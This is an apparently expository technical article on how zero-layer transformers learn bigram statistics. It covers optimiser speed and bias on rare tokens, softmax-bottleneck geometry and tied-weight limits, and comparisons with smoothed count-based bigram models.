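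Under Zipf's law, tokens of rank 101 to 1,000 make up about as much of the text as those of rank 1,001 to 10,000. Each tenfold increase in training therefore removes about the same amount of error, roughly a fifth of the initial total for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Kunstner and Bach show that the number of steps needed to reduce the error to a fraction ε of its initial value grows as V^(1−ε), where V is the vocabulary size. For a reduction to 10%, the number of steps grows as V^0.9, which is nearly linear.

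Sign descent replaces each slope with its sign, so every entry of the matrix moves by the same amount η at each step, however rare its token. Most language models are trained with Adam, an optimiser that rescales the update for each weight separately, and Kunstner and Bach use sign descent as a simple stand-in for it.

The number of steps sign descent needs grows only as √V. If p is the largest probability in a column, reaching it from zero in T steps requires a step size η of about p/T. Entries that have reached their targets keep jumping back and forth across them, with an error of about η/2. Across V entries, the squared errors add up to about Vη²/4, or Vp²/(4T²). To keep this sum small compared with p², T must grow in proportion to √V.

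The next table gives approximate numbers of steps for removing 90% of the initial error, calculated from their formulas for an exact Zipf law.

| Vocabulary size | Gradient descent | Sign descent |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 190 | 40 |
| 10,000 | 1,400 | 120 |
| 50,000 | 5,500 | 260 |

Kunstner and Bach checked the theory on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, using four tokenizers with vocabularies from 1,000 to 31,622 tokens. They counted every pair and used the real frequencies to calculate the loss after each number of steps. With the largest vocabulary, both methods followed the predicted curves closely but not exactly. The number of steps needed grew with vocabulary size about as fast as predicted.

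### What changes with two matrices

Kunstner and Bach analyse a full V by V matrix rather than a product of two smaller ones, and they leave factorised models and cross-entropy for future work. Their step counts therefore don't apply directly to a zero-layer transformer. Their analysis also doesn't cover the error that remains when the width is narrow, because a full matrix has no such error.

Factorisation could speed up the learning of rare tokens. Every pair in the text helps to train W_U, so the model can reuse directions learned from common tokens when it predicts what follows a rare one. For each rare current token, it only has to learn d embedding numbers instead of V probabilities. But factorisation could also slow training down, because the gradient of each matrix is multiplied by the other matrix, and both usually start small. Which effect is stronger on real bigrams is an open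 question.

A rare token's embedding gets very little training because, in a zero-layer transformer, its column of W_E receives a gradient only from batches in which that token is the current one. *TIDE* (2026) compares a token that occurs once in a training run with one that occurs about a million times. It estimates that the rare token's embedding receives at most 1/100,000 of the common token's gradient signal, measured as the sum of squared gradient lengths.

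That bound is too strict because it assumes that the probability of finding the common token in a batch grows in proportion to the batch size. The common token makes up 0.83% of the text and each batch has 16,384 tokens, which gives an impossible probability of 136. With the probability capped at 1, the same assumptions give a bound of about 1/700. The gap is still large, but it is limited because a common token gets at most one update per training step.

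### When the optimiser itself is biased against rare tokens

Adam may not solve the problem of rare tokens, even though the speed of sign descent suggests it should. Kar (2026) gives a reason in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*. Kunstner and Bach calculate every gradient from the whole dataset, whereas real training uses small random batches, most of which don't contain a given rare token.

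The gradient pushes a rare token's logit up strongly in batches where it is the correct next token, and down slightly in batches without it. Ordinary gradient descent adds these pushes, and they balance when the predicted probability equals the true frequency. Adam divides each push by a running average of recent gradient sizes. This average is largest just after the token has appeared, so Adam weakens the strong upward push more than the small downward ones.

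Kar solves a simplified case exactly. The model has only output biases, the token appears at regular intervals, and the optimiser is RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum. If q is the token's true frequency, training settles at a predicted probability p, where

p/q = κ / (2(e^(κ/2) − 1)), with κ = (1 − β₂)/(qB)

Here B is the number of tokens in a batch, and β₂ controls how quickly the running average discounts old gradients. With β₂ = 0.95 and batches of 4,096 tokens, the rarest token in our Zipf vocabulary of 50,000 has a κ of about 7. Its predicted probability would settle at about a ninth of its true frequency. Neither a smaller learning rate nor longer training changes this.

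The bias was even larger in simulations where rare tokens appeared at random times. With sign descent on small batches, the logit of any token that appears in fewer than half of the batches keeps falling without reaching a balance. Kar also trained a small language model on sequences generated from a known bigram table of 2,048 tokens, and the biased optimisers matched the table less well there too.

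Larger batches reduce the bias. With a million tokens per batch, the same formula gives the rarest token 99% of its true frequency. Training a zero-layer transformer on exact pair counts avoids the bias altogether, because each step then includes every token.

### Token frequencies before token pairs

At the start of training, the logits are all close to zero and the loss is close to ln V. The model can reduce the loss fastest by learning how common each token is overall. All columns can use the same list of logits for this, so every pair in the text contributes to it, while only the pairs that begin with *Hong* carry information about what follows *Hong*.

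In the January 2026 blog post *Unigram toy model is surprisingly rich*, Liu studied this stage separately, using a model with only an embedding and an unembedding. The next token in the training data was independent of the current one, so the model could learn only token frequencies. One dimension can store these frequencies if the weights are not tied.

The lowest possible loss is then the entropy of the token frequencies. For a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens that follows Zipf's law, Liu calculates this as 7.57 nats, compared with 10.83 for a uniform guess. In other researchers' training runs, a language model's loss began falling more slowly at around 7.5 when training started at the full learning rate, without warmup. Liu hypothesizes that the model had learned little beyond token frequencies by then.

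The match may be a coincidence, because the entropy depends heavily on the exponent. With the exponent of 0.94 that Enoch and Dohmatob measured on OpenWebText2, the same calculation gives about 8.1 nats.

*Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) gives more direct evidence for the order of learning. It tracks how far the predictions of several language models were from unigram and bigram statistics during training. The models first moved towards the unigram frequencies, then towards the bigram probabilities, and later away from both as they learned to use more context. BERT and GPT-2, two of the transformers in the study, have no built-in preference for the previous token, so the order seems to come from the task and the data. A zero-layer transformer can't use more context, so bigram probabilities are its final stage.

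Among the pair statistics, training should learn patterns that many tokens share before one-off pairs, for the same reason that it learns token frequencies before pair statistics. Limited width and unfinished training therefore tend to cause errors in the same part of the table, and a poor prediction after a rare token could come from either. Continuing to train on the exact counts with the width fixed can distinguish them. Any error that remains once the loss stops falling comes from the width, or from gradient descent getting stuck in a poor solution.

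### Frequent tokens can fit badly too

Much of the misfit on rare contexts comes from the counts. In Izzo's comparison of the Pythia models with counted next-token distributions, the median context in the worst-fitting tenth of the sample occurred only twice in the corpus. With so few occurrences, a model that spreads its prediction over several sensible continuations is probably closer to the truth than the count is.

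The poor fit on frequent contexts with many likely continuations is harder to dismiss. Among contexts that occur at least 10,000 times, the rank correlation between the entropy of the counts and the size of the misfit was 0.81 for the 12-billion-parameter model. One context it fits badly is the start of a Java line that declares a text variable, which occurs 14,151 times and can continue with many different names. The model's distribution overlapped little with the counted one and was even more spread out.

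The earlier formula for the excess loss suggests that such contexts are difficult because errors in the logits increase the loss more when the prediction is spread over many tokens. Suppose the logits in the column for token a have independent random errors with variance σ². The expected excess loss after a is then about ½σ²(1 − Σ_b P(b | a)²). If one next token has a probability of 99%, the excess loss is about 0.01σ². If 100 next tokens are equally likely, it is about 0.5σ², or 50 times as much.

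Common words like *the* and *of* are the difficult ones for a zero-layer transformer to fit. Because they are frequent, they train faster and get more of the model's width, but they also need more accurate logits. A rare token with one fixed successor may be easier to fit than its frequency suggests.

Izzo's results with freely trained vectors show that width alone doesn't explain the poor fit. Among the frequent, high-entropy cases, longer contexts also fit better than short ones, with a rank correlation of −0.70 between length and misfit. Izzo suggests that single-token contexts contribute so little to a transformer's total loss that training doesn't fit them exactly. This explanation cannot apply to a zero-layer transformer, which has only single-token contexts.

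## Which combinations of next tokens can a narrow model not express?

Each current token has its own embedding, but all current tokens share the rows of W_U. The positions of those rows make some combinations of next tokens impossible to express with any embedding. These limits are the same for common and rare current tokens. Training can change them only by moving the rows, which also changes the predictions after other tokens.

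### Four rows in a parallelogram

Take four next tokens whose rows in W_U satisfy

u₁ + u₃ = u₂ + u₄

The rows are then the corners of a parallelogram, with 1 opposite 3 and 2 opposite 4. Taking the dot product of both sides with any embedding gives z₁ + z₃ = z₂ + z₄. Softmax divides every exponential by the same normaliser, so for every current token

p₁ p₃ = p₂ p₄

If p₁ and p₃ are both large, p₂ and p₄ cannot both be small.

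The square in the four-city example is a parallelogram, with *Francisco* opposite *York* and *Angeles* opposite *Kong*, so the model's probabilities for *Francisco* and *York* have the same product, x, as those for *Angeles* and *Kong*. Suppose a fifth current token comes before *Francisco* half the time and before *York* the other half. Two positive numbers with product x add up to at least 2√x, so the four probabilities add up to at least 4√x. They add up to 1, so x is at most 1/16. The loss, −½ ln x, is therefore at least ln 4. The entropy after the fifth token is ln 2, so the excess loss is at least ln 2. The best embedding is the zero vector, which gives each city a probability of 0.25.

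Uneven proportions cause a similar error. If *Francisco* follows 90% of the time and *York* 10%, the model's best prediction is 0.81 for *Francisco*, 0.09 each for *Angeles* and *Kong*, and 0.01 for *York*. *York* gets a tenth of its true probability, while *Angeles* and *Kong*, which never follow, each get nine times as much as *York*. The excess loss is 0.33.

Two cities at neighbouring corners can share almost all the probability. For example, the embedding (R, R) gives *Francisco* and *Angeles* a logit of R each and the other two cities −R, so the first two dominate when R is large. Training could move *Francisco* and *York* to neighbouring corners, but a square has two diagonals, so two of the six pairs of cities would still be opposite each other.

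*Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions* (Chang and McCallum, 2022) describes the same problem in GPT-2. In one of its prompts, a jester debates whether to bow to the woman or the king first and then decides on one of them, so the next word should be "woman" or "king". But the rows for "king", "queen", "woman" and "man" roughly form a parallelogram with "king" and "woman" at opposite corners, because contexts that favour "queen" over "king" tend to favour "woman" over "man" by a similar factor. In the illustration, GPT-2 gives "king" a probability of 0.70, "queen" 0.15, "woman" 0.05 and "man" 0.02.

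These numbers don't satisfy the equation exactly. The product for "king" and "woman" is 0.035, and the product for "queen" and "man" is 0.003, so the parallelogram can only be approximate. If ε = u₁ + u₃ − u₂ − u₄ is the amount by which it fails to close, then for an embedding e

p₁ p₃ / (p₂ p₄) = exp(ε · e)

In a worked example, Chang and McCallum assume that ε has length at most 0.01 and that the vector before the unembedding has length at most 20. The ratio then cannot exceed e^0.2, or about 1.22. If ε had length 0.5, the ratio could reach e^10, or about 22,000, so even a moderate departure from the parallelogram makes the limit too loose to matter.

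They point out that more width doesn't help as long as the parallelogram holds exactly. In a zero-layer transformer, however, training can use extra width to break the parallelogram where that fits the data better. For most current tokens, the parallelogram reflects a real pattern and saves dimensions. After "pregnant", for example, "queen" becomes more likely relative to "king", and "woman" relative to "man". The loss is higher only for current tokens that break the pattern.

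To avoid the problem, Chang and McCallum give each context several vectors and use different ones for different parts of the vocabulary, so the four words are less likely to share a vector. They report that this improved GPT-2's perplexity about twice as much as the mixture of softmaxes did, especially in ambiguous contexts. Their method also draws on more of the network's internal vectors, so the gain doesn't isolate the effect of parallelograms. For a zero-layer transformer, the constraint follows from the algebra, but how much it worsens predictions of real bigrams is unknown.

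### How many successors fit in a given width

Parallelograms are a special case of a limit that applies to any group of d + 2 or more tokens. By Radon's theorem, any d + 2 points in d dimensions can be split into two groups so that some weighted average of the first group equals some weighted average of the second. If the points are rows of W_U, the same weighted averages of the two groups' logits are also equal, so the tokens in one group cannot all have higher logits than the tokens in the other.

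At width 768, every set of 770 tokens contains two such groups, and the smaller one has at most 385 members. If the successors of a current token are exactly the members of one group, the model must also give substantial probability to the other group. If the two groups have the same size and the same unweighted average, and the successors are all equally likely, the excess loss is at least ln 2, as in the square.

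There is also a guarantee in the other direction. A width of 2k is enough to approximate, as closely as we like, any bigram table in which each token has at most k possible successors. To see why, give each next token b a different number t_b, and let its row of W_U be

(t_b, t_b², …, t_b^2k)

The logit of b is then a polynomial in t_b, and the embedding contains the coefficients. For a current token with successors 1 to k, choose the polynomial

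−R (t − t₁)² (t − t₂)² ⋯ (t − t_k)²

The polynomial has degree 2k, is zero at the k successors and is negative everywhere else. The rows have no entry for the constant term, but this doesn't matter because a constant shifts all the logits equally. As R grows, the probability of every token outside the k successors approaches zero. Adding a second polynomial, of degree at most k − 1, gives the successors the right relative probabilities.

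For k = 1, this gives the width of 2 in the circle example and in Godey and Artzi's result about the most likely token. Godey and Artzi also cite a 2026 result by Basri and Jacobs that extends their own to more complex truncated distributions. For k = 2, the construction explains why four dimensions were enough for Liu's walks with two possible next steps, however many points the circle had. Liu's guess of 2k dimensions is therefore always enough in principle. When the vocabulary has more than 2k tokens, Radon's theorem implies that no smaller width works for every table of this kind, although a particular table may need less.

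A width of 768 therefore covers up to 384 successors for each token. Many rare tokens fall within that limit, but *the* has thousands of possible successors. The construction is also impractical, because powers as high as 768 need far more numerical precision than training uses. It shows only that the width doesn't rule out any arrangement of next tokens for tokens with few successors.

### Tokens that can never rank first

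A single next token can also be impossible to predict confidently. This happens when its row is a weighted average of other rows, or equivalently, lies in their convex hull. The token's logit is then the same weighted average of the other tokens' logits, so it can never be higher than all of them.

*Dog* is such a token in the seven-token model from the first section. Its row, (1, 0.3), is a weighted average of the rows for *mat* (60%), *cat* (35.3%) and *on* (4.7%). No embedding can give *dog* a probability above about 0.29, and at that maximum *mat* gets about 0.38.

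This is not a problem after *the*, where *dog* should have a probability of 0.25. But if the vocabulary also had a token that was always followed by *dog*, the excess loss after that token would be at least −log 0.29, or 1.24. Training would then tend to move the row for *dog* outwards.

Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, tested how often this happens in trained models. They credit Demeter and colleagues (2020) with the convex-hull proof for language models without biases. Demeter and colleagues also found that recurrent language models gave less probability than a smoothed count-based model to words that appeared to lie inside the hull. The effect began to weaken as the width approached 200.

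Demeter and colleagues' search method could miss many such tokens. On the first 10 dimensions of a model, it found only 68% of those found by an exact method. Grivas and colleagues therefore tested each token in up to two stages. They started with the token's own row as the embedding, and whenever another token ranked higher, they reflected the embedding across the boundary where the two tokens tie. If the token still didn't rank first after a fixed number of reflections, they used linear programming to decide whether any embedding could put it first.

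Grivas and colleagues tested 7 language models and 143 translation models, with widths from 256 to 1,024. Every token in the language models could rank first. Thirteen of the translation models had tokens that could never rank first, but these tokens were rare and mostly noise, so the researchers don't expect them to affect translation quality.

The geometry of wide models helps to explain why these tokens are so rare. If all the rows had the same length, every token would rank first when the embedding pointed along its own row, so only tokens with unusually short rows might never rank first. In 768 dimensions, if the other 50,000 rows have length 1 and random directions, their largest dot product with a given direction is about 0.15. A token whose row is longer than 0.15 still ranks first when the embedding points along it. In two dimensions, some of the other rows point in almost the same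 direction as any given row, so a token's row must be almost as long as theirs for the token to rank first.

A zero-layer transformer also doesn't need every token to be able to rank first, because many tokens are not the most likely successor of any current token. Grivas and colleagues tested deeper models, but the same search would work on the W_U of a zero-layer transformer.

A model that can put each city first may still be unable to rank the others correctly. Grivas and colleagues show that a model of width 2 can produce only 12 of the 24 possible orders of four next tokens. Moving the rows changes which orders are possible but generally not how many. The square is an exception and allows only 8, because its opposite sides are parallel.

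### Probability on pairs that never occur

In the square, the model gave half the probability after the fifth current token to cities that never follow it. Such leakage can also be small and spread over thousands of tokens. If the model gives unseen pairs a total probability of 0.5% at each step, the loss hardly rises, but a 100-token text sampled from the model has about a 39% chance of containing at least one such pair. Text generators often discard unlikely tokens before sampling, which removes this thinly spread leakage. Discarding them would not help in the square, because the wrong cities are as likely as the right ones.

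Part of this leakage comes from unfinished training, since the logits of unseen pairs fall more and more slowly. The rest comes from the narrow width, because lowering the logit of one unseen pair means changing a row of W_U or a column of W_E, which also changes the logits of other pairs.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) study these side effects in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. The weights they consider are the entries of a product such as W_U W_E, each of which connects one input directly to one output. They propose two definitions of an interference weight. The first defines interference as the difference between the narrow model's weights and the weights it would ideally have. The second counts a weight as interference if setting it alone to zero lowers the loss or leaves it about the same.

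One toy model resembles a zero-layer transformer. It compresses 128 inputs into 16 dimensions and expands them into 128 outputs, using two separate matrices. The target is a sparse table of connections between inputs and outputs, arranged in eight blocks. The outputs pass through a ReLU instead of a softmax, so negative values become zero. Real and interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding the small weights would not have separated them.

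In a simpler model, two networks trained with different random seeds both had large, positive real weights, but their interference weights were unrelated. In the city square example, the seed likewise determines which of the wrong cities gets the lowest probability.

Olah and colleagues describe these results as very preliminary, and a replication supports them only partly. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the larger toy model in *Matryoshka Attribution*, but could reproduce its behaviour consistently only by freezing the first matrix at random values. Training both matrices, as in a zero-layer transformer, may therefore give different results. In the frozen version, they ranked the weights with a method that learns which ones matter. Keeping only the top-ranked weights gave a lower loss than keeping them all, so some of the discarded weights had been raising the loss.

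In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) measured interference in a one-layer transformer trained on text, with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a width of 256. The model's embedding and unembedding together have 2.1 million numbers, which determine 16.8 million token-to-token weights on the direct path. The largest of these weights for the token "IN" was to "utions", which never came after "IN" in the training data.

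To measure a weight's effect, they compared the model's average loss with and without it. For a zero-layer transformer, their formula gives a simple result when b never follows a. Removing a weight w from the logit of b changes the average loss by

P(a) log[1 − Q(b | a)(1 − e^−w)]

This is negative whenever w is positive, so removing the weight always helps. If Q(b | a) is 1% and w is 3, the loss after a falls by about 0.0095. (The result depends on the arbitrary constant in each column of logits, so the columns should be centred first.)

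The weight from "IN" to "utions" was harmful by this measure, but it hardly affected the predictions because the attention and MLP paths usually brought the logit of "utions" back down. Its estimated effect was about a thousandth that of the strongest weights from "IN". In a random sample of all the model's weights, the helpful weights' total benefit was about 13 times the harmful weights' total harm.

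A zero-layer transformer has no other paths to correct such a weight. The token with the largest logit in a column is always the one the model predicts as most likely, so an error like "IN" followed by "utions" would raise the loss much more, and training would correct it more strongly. Leakage in a zero-layer transformer should therefore be mostly smaller errors. Unfinished training may also explain part of the interference in the one-layer model, since its loss was still falling when training stopped.

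### Tied weights

Tied weights add limits that no width can remove. W_U is then the transpose of W_E, so the logit of b after a is the dot product of their embeddings, e_a · e_b. The logit of a after b is the same number. If Z_a is the softmax normaliser after a, then

Z_a Q(b | a) = exp(e_a · e_b) = Z_b Q(a | b)

The normalisers, scaled to sum to 1, are the long-run frequencies of the tokens in text sampled from the model. The equation then means that the pairs *a b* and *b a* are equally common in this text.

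A tied model also has almost the same loss on a text and on its reversal. Reversing the text leaves every dot product between neighbours unchanged, and each token except the first and last contributes its log Z once in each direction. The model's loss on the text is therefore at least the conditional entropy of a corpus made of the original text and its reversal.

Suppose the token after "Barack" is always "Obama", and half of the occurrences of "Obama" come right after "Barack". In the combined corpus, only half of the tokens after "Barack" are "Obama", and the other half are words that normally precede "Barack", such as "President". A quarter of the tokens after "Obama" are "Barack". A model that matched these statistics would give "Obama" a probability of 0.5 after "Barack" instead of the correct 1, and "Barack" a probability of 0.25 after "Obama" instead of the correct 0.

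Even these predictions are out of reach, because tied weights also favour repetition. The squared distance between two embeddings cannot be negative, so e_a · e_a + e_b · e_b is at least 2 e_a · e_b. The normalisers cancel as before, which gives

Q(a | a) Q(b | b) ≥ Q(b | a) Q(a | b)

With the probabilities above, the right-hand side is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. The probabilities of "Barack Barack" and "Obama Obama" would have to multiply to at least 0.125, for example at about 35% each. Since both repetitions are very rare in English, the model has to lower the probability of "Obama" after "Barack", of "Barack" after "Obama", or both.

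On some texts, a tied model can do no better than a uniform guess. Suppose a text repeats "Barack Obama said" endlessly. Each word determines the next, so the entropy is zero. Let F be the product of the model's probabilities for the three correct next words. The product for the three reversed pairs is also F, and the product for each word followed by itself is at least F. Because the probabilities after each word sum to 1, Hölder's inequality gives 3F^(1/3) ≤ 1. The loss is therefore at least ln 3, the same as for a uniform guess among the three words. With separate embedding and unembedding matrices, two dimensions are enough to bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero.

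Output biases remove neither limit, because they multiply both sides of the repetition inequality by the same factor and leave pairs equally common in both directions. A matrix between the embedding and the unembedding, like the one in Liu's experiments, removes both limits if training can make it asymmetric. Layer normalisation before the unembedding can also break the exact symmetry, because it rescales the embedding of the current token but not the rows of W_U. In a deeper tied transformer, the layers can supply the missing information about word order, although the direct path W_Eᵀ W_E stays symmetric.

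These limits are mathematical facts about the architecture, while the available measurements of tied models are of how similar their token embeddings are. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) compared the embeddings of dozens of open language models. In one group, the average similarity between two tokens' embeddings was well above zero, typically between 0.1 and 0.9, and nearly all of these models had tied weights. Tying doesn't fully explain the difference, because a few tied models had low similarities and some untied ones had high ones.

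The pattern may arise partly because the model has to store token frequencies. Suppose every embedding e_a is the sum of a shared vector c and a small vector of its own, r_a. The logit e_a · e_b then contains the term c · r_b, which doesn't depend on the current token a and can represent how common b is. The terms c · c and c · r_a are the same for every next token b, so they cancel in softmax. With a longer c, smaller r vectors can produce the same c · r_b, so the remaining term r_a · r_b can be as small as necessary. A tied model without biases can therefore learn token frequencies almost exactly, with all its embeddings pointing in nearly the same direction.

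## How does it compare with a bigram model built from counts?

A table of counts has the lowest loss any bigram model can reach on the training text, so a zero-layer transformer can at best match it there. On new text the raw table fails because it gives zero probability to every pair missing from the training text. Count-based models therefore need smoothing, which moves some probability from seen pairs to unseen ones. A low rank also has a smoothing effect. On large corpora, low-rank models have done best when added to smoothed counts rather than replacing them.

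### Training text and new text

The loss of the raw count model on its training text is the conditional entropy, which is 0.43 for the cat-and-dog text.

Suppose the next sentence is "the dog." The pair *dog .* never occurs in the first two sentences, so the raw table gives the full stop a probability of zero after *dog*. The loss on this pair is minus the logarithm of zero, which is infinite, so the average loss is infinite too, however good the other predictions are. Softmax keeps a zero-layer transformer's loss on the same pair finite, though it can still be large.

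More text makes unseen pairs rarer but doesn't eliminate them. Saul and Pereira (1997), in *Aggregate and mixed-order Markov models for statistical language processing*, counted word pairs in 78 million words of business news, with a 60,000-word vocabulary. In 13 million words of similar text set aside for testing, the raw table assigned zero probability to 4.5% of the words.

Comparisons between models therefore use held-out text, which none of the models has trained on. Most report perplexity, which is e to the power of the average loss, so lowering perplexity by 1% means lowering the average loss by about 0.01.

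### Three ways to smooth the counts

The simplest method, add-one smoothing, pretends that every possible pair occurred once more than it did. With C(a) for the number of pairs that begin with a, the formula is

P(b | a) = (C(a, b) + 1) / (C(a) + V)

In the cat-and-dog text, *dog* begins one pair and the vocabulary has seven tokens, so the full stop gets a probability of (0 + 1)/(1 + 7) = 0.125 after *dog*. The probability of *sat*, the only token that follows *dog*, drops from 1 to 0.25.

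With a real vocabulary, the drop is far larger. If *Hong* occurs 100 times, always followed by *Kong*, then adding 1 to each count with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens lowers the probability of *Kong* after *Hong* from 100% to 101/50,100, or 0.2%. Adding a number smaller than 1 reduces this distortion. But in *An Empirical Study of Smoothing Techniques for Language Modeling*, Chen and Goodman (1996) found that additive smoothing performed poorly even when they tuned the number. They also point out that it gives "burnish the" and "burnish thou" the same probability if neither has occurred, although *the* is much more common than *thou*.

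Interpolation avoids that problem by mixing the bigram probability with the next token's overall frequency, P(b):

P(b | a) = λ C(a, b)/C(a) + (1 − λ) P(b)

The weight λ is between 0 and 1. The full stop is the next token in 2 of the 13 pairs, so with λ = 0.7 its probability after *dog* is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 2/13 = 0.046. λ has to be chosen using separate text, because on the training text the best value is always 1, which means no smoothing.

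A single λ gives the counts the same weight for every token, even though they are more reliable for common tokens than for rare ones. Peto (1994), in *A Comparison of Two Smoothing Methods for Word Bigram Models*, tested a formula by David MacKay that sets the weight of the counts to C(a)/(C(a) + α). In an early trial the best α was about 14, so a word that occurred 14 times would get half its prediction from its own counts. Peto trained this model on two million words of Canadian parliamentary debates and compared it with an interpolated model that had 15 values of λ for words of different frequencies. The perplexities were almost the same, at 89.1 for MacKay's model and 88.5 for the interpolated one.

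Kneser–Ney smoothing changes what the model falls back on. *Francisco* may be a common word in a corpus, but it follows almost nothing except *San*, so its overall frequency overstates how likely it is after a word it has never followed. Kneser–Ney replaces the frequency with the number of different tokens that come before b. It subtracts a fixed discount D, between 0 and 1, from every positive count and uses the probability this frees for the fallback:

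P(b | a) = max(C(a, b) − D, 0)/C(a) + [D N(a)/C(a)] × M(b)/M

Here N(a) is the number of different tokens that follow a, M(b) is the number of different tokens that precede b, and M is the number of different pairs in the text. The cat-and-dog text has 10 different pairs, and two tokens, *cat* and *mat*, precede the full stop. Only one token follows *dog*, so with D = 0.75 the probability of the full stop after *dog* is 0.75 × 2/10 = 0.15.

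*Cat* and the full stop are each the next token in 2 of the 13 pairs, but *cat* follows *the* both times. Interpolation gives them the same probability after *dog*, whereas Kneser–Ney makes *cat* half as likely as the full stop. Kneser–Ney's predictions, averaged over all the current tokens in the training text, also exactly match each next token's frequency there.

### How low rank fills the gaps

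Interpolation and Kneser–Ney smoothing each use a single fallback distribution for the whole vocabulary. The current token affects only the weight that distribution gets. A low-rank model can also use what it has learned from similar current tokens. *Rank and Sparsity in Language Processing* (Hutchinson, 2013) gives the example of "she wore fuchsia socks and" and "she wore magenta socks and", which should lead to similar predictions. Likewise, in a bigram model, a word that has followed *magenta* but never *fuchsia* should be a plausible successor of *fuchsia*.

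Saul and Pereira's aggregate Markov model does this with word classes. Each current word belongs to C classes with different probabilities, and each class has its own distribution over next words:

P(b | a) = Σ_c P(b | c) P(c | a)

The table of these probabilities is the product of a V by C matrix and a C by V matrix, so its rank is at most C and storing it takes 2CV numbers. The model predicts overall frequencies when there is one class and can reproduce the raw counts when there are V classes.

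The cat-and-dog table needs five classes for an exact fit. With four, the training loss is lowest when *cat*, *dog* and *mat* share a class. Of the four pairs that begin with these nouns, two end in *sat* and two in a full stop, so *sat* and the full stop each get a probability of 0.5 after any of the three nouns. The table below compares the methods' predictions after *dog*.

| Method | sat | full stop | the | cat |
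|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw counts | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Add-one | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Interpolation, λ = 0.7 | 0.746 | 0.046 | 0.069 | 0.046 |
| Kneser–Ney, D = 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| Four classes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

After *dog*, only the class model gives the full stop more probability than *the*, which makes no sense there. But its training loss is 0.11 higher than the raw table's, and some of its probabilities are still zero. In *Near-Optimal Smoothing of Structured Conditional Probability Matrices*, Falahatgar, Ohannessian and Orlitsky (2016) note that factorising the counts can't remove all the zeros, because every class gives a probability of zero to a next word that never occurs in the training text.

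Hutchinson shows that standard smoothing methods also approximately lower the rank of the probability table. Interpolation, the easiest case to check, multiplies each column's difference from the overall frequencies by λ. When λ is zero, all the columns are the same, so the table has rank one.

Falahatgar and colleagues also calculated how much a low rank can reduce the loss. Suppose m classes exactly describe the true table for V tokens. With n training pairs, the lowest excess loss on new text that any method can guarantee is proportional to Vm/n, apart from logarithmic factors. Ignoring the classes and adding ½ to every cell of the full table can give an excess loss V/m times as large. For 50,000 tokens and 50 classes, that factor is 1,000. But the result assumes the true table has a low rank, and real text also contains many one-off pairs like *Hong Kong*.

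A zero-layer transformer smooths in a similar way, but through its logits. Each time *dog sat* occurs in training, the update moves the embedding of *dog* towards the row for *sat* in W_U. This raises the logits of all tokens whose rows point in a similar direction, perhaps *slept* and *barked*, even if they have never followed *dog*.

This smoothing is less dependable than that of a class model. In a class model, the prediction after a rare word is an average of class distributions, so it can't be more concentrated than the most concentrated class. In a zero-layer transformer, training can keep lengthening the embedding. If *dog* has been followed only by *sat*, and some embedding ranks *sat* first, a long enough embedding brings the probability of *sat* as close to 1 as we like. Any probability *slept* gained early in training then shrinks towards 0. A narrow width alone therefore doesn't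 stop the model from memorising a rare token's only successor. To keep the smoothing, we have to stop training early or penalise large weights.

### Low-rank models against smoothed counts

Saul and Pereira trained their class model on the 78 million words of business news. The table below gives the perplexity on the held-out text and the excess loss on the training text, which is calculated from their training perplexities.

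| Classes | Held-out perplexity | Excess loss on training text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 965 | 2.05 |
| 2 | 772 | 1.83 |
| 4 | 544 | 1.48 |
| 8 | 402 | 1.17 |
| 16 | 332 | 0.98 |
| 32 | 283 | 0.81 |
| Full table of counts | infinite | 0 |

Going from 16 to 32 classes removes only 17% of the excess, whereas doubling the width roughly halved it in Liu's random tables. Some of the remaining 0.81 is not worth removing, since the full table's training loss is low partly because it fits pairs that occurred by chance. With 32 classes, the training perplexity was 279, close to the held-out value, so the model had hardly overfitted. It also gave every pair in the held-out text a nonzero probability.

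On its own, however, the class model was much worse than smoothed counts. A bigram table interpolated with overall word frequencies reached a held-out perplexity of 167.1, a loss 0.53 lower than the 32-class model's. The classes were more useful as a fallback, since the perplexity fell to 161.7 when Saul and Pereira interpolated the bigram table with the 32-class model instead of the word frequencies.

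Nearly all of that gain came from unseen pairs, whose perplexity fell from about 293,000 to 151,000. Both numbers exceed the vocabulary size because a smoothed model gives most of its probability to pairs it has seen, leaving unseen pairs with less than a uniform guess would give them. Unseen pairs make up 4.5% of the text, so halving their perplexity lowers the average loss by about 0.03. Saul and Pereira didn't compare their model with Kneser–Ney, which has a better fallback than overall word frequencies.

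Falahatgar and colleagues did include Kneser–Ney, in a test that used only bigrams. They trained models of rank 50 on three small corpora: the French play *Tartuffe*, the book of Genesis in English, and a shortened version of the Brown corpus of American English. Their method alternates between updating the two factors and smoothing them. In their experiments on artificial data, smoothing the counts before factorising them worked badly, and sometimes did worse than smoothing the full table without using its low rank. The perplexities below come from the losses they report.

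| Corpus | Training words | Vocabulary | Add-½ | Kneser–Ney | Rank 50 with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Tartuffe* | 9,300 | 2,800 | 1,314 | 316 | 297 |
| Genesis | 19,000 | 4,400 | 1,486 | 309 | 289 |
| Brown, shortened | 20,000 | 10,500 | 6,953 | 2,209 | 2,016 |

The low-rank model beat Kneser–Ney by 6–9% on all three corpora. They are tiny, though, with two to five words of training text for each word in the vocabulary. Counts are least reliable when there is so little data, so this is where sharing information between words helps most.

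Hutchinson, Ostendorf and Fazel (2011), in *Low Rank Language Models for Small Training Sets*, likewise found that a low-rank model had lower perplexity than standard smoothing when the training set was small. They represented the joint probabilities of word sequences as a low-rank tensor, a table with more than two dimensions, and chose the entries that made the training text most likely.

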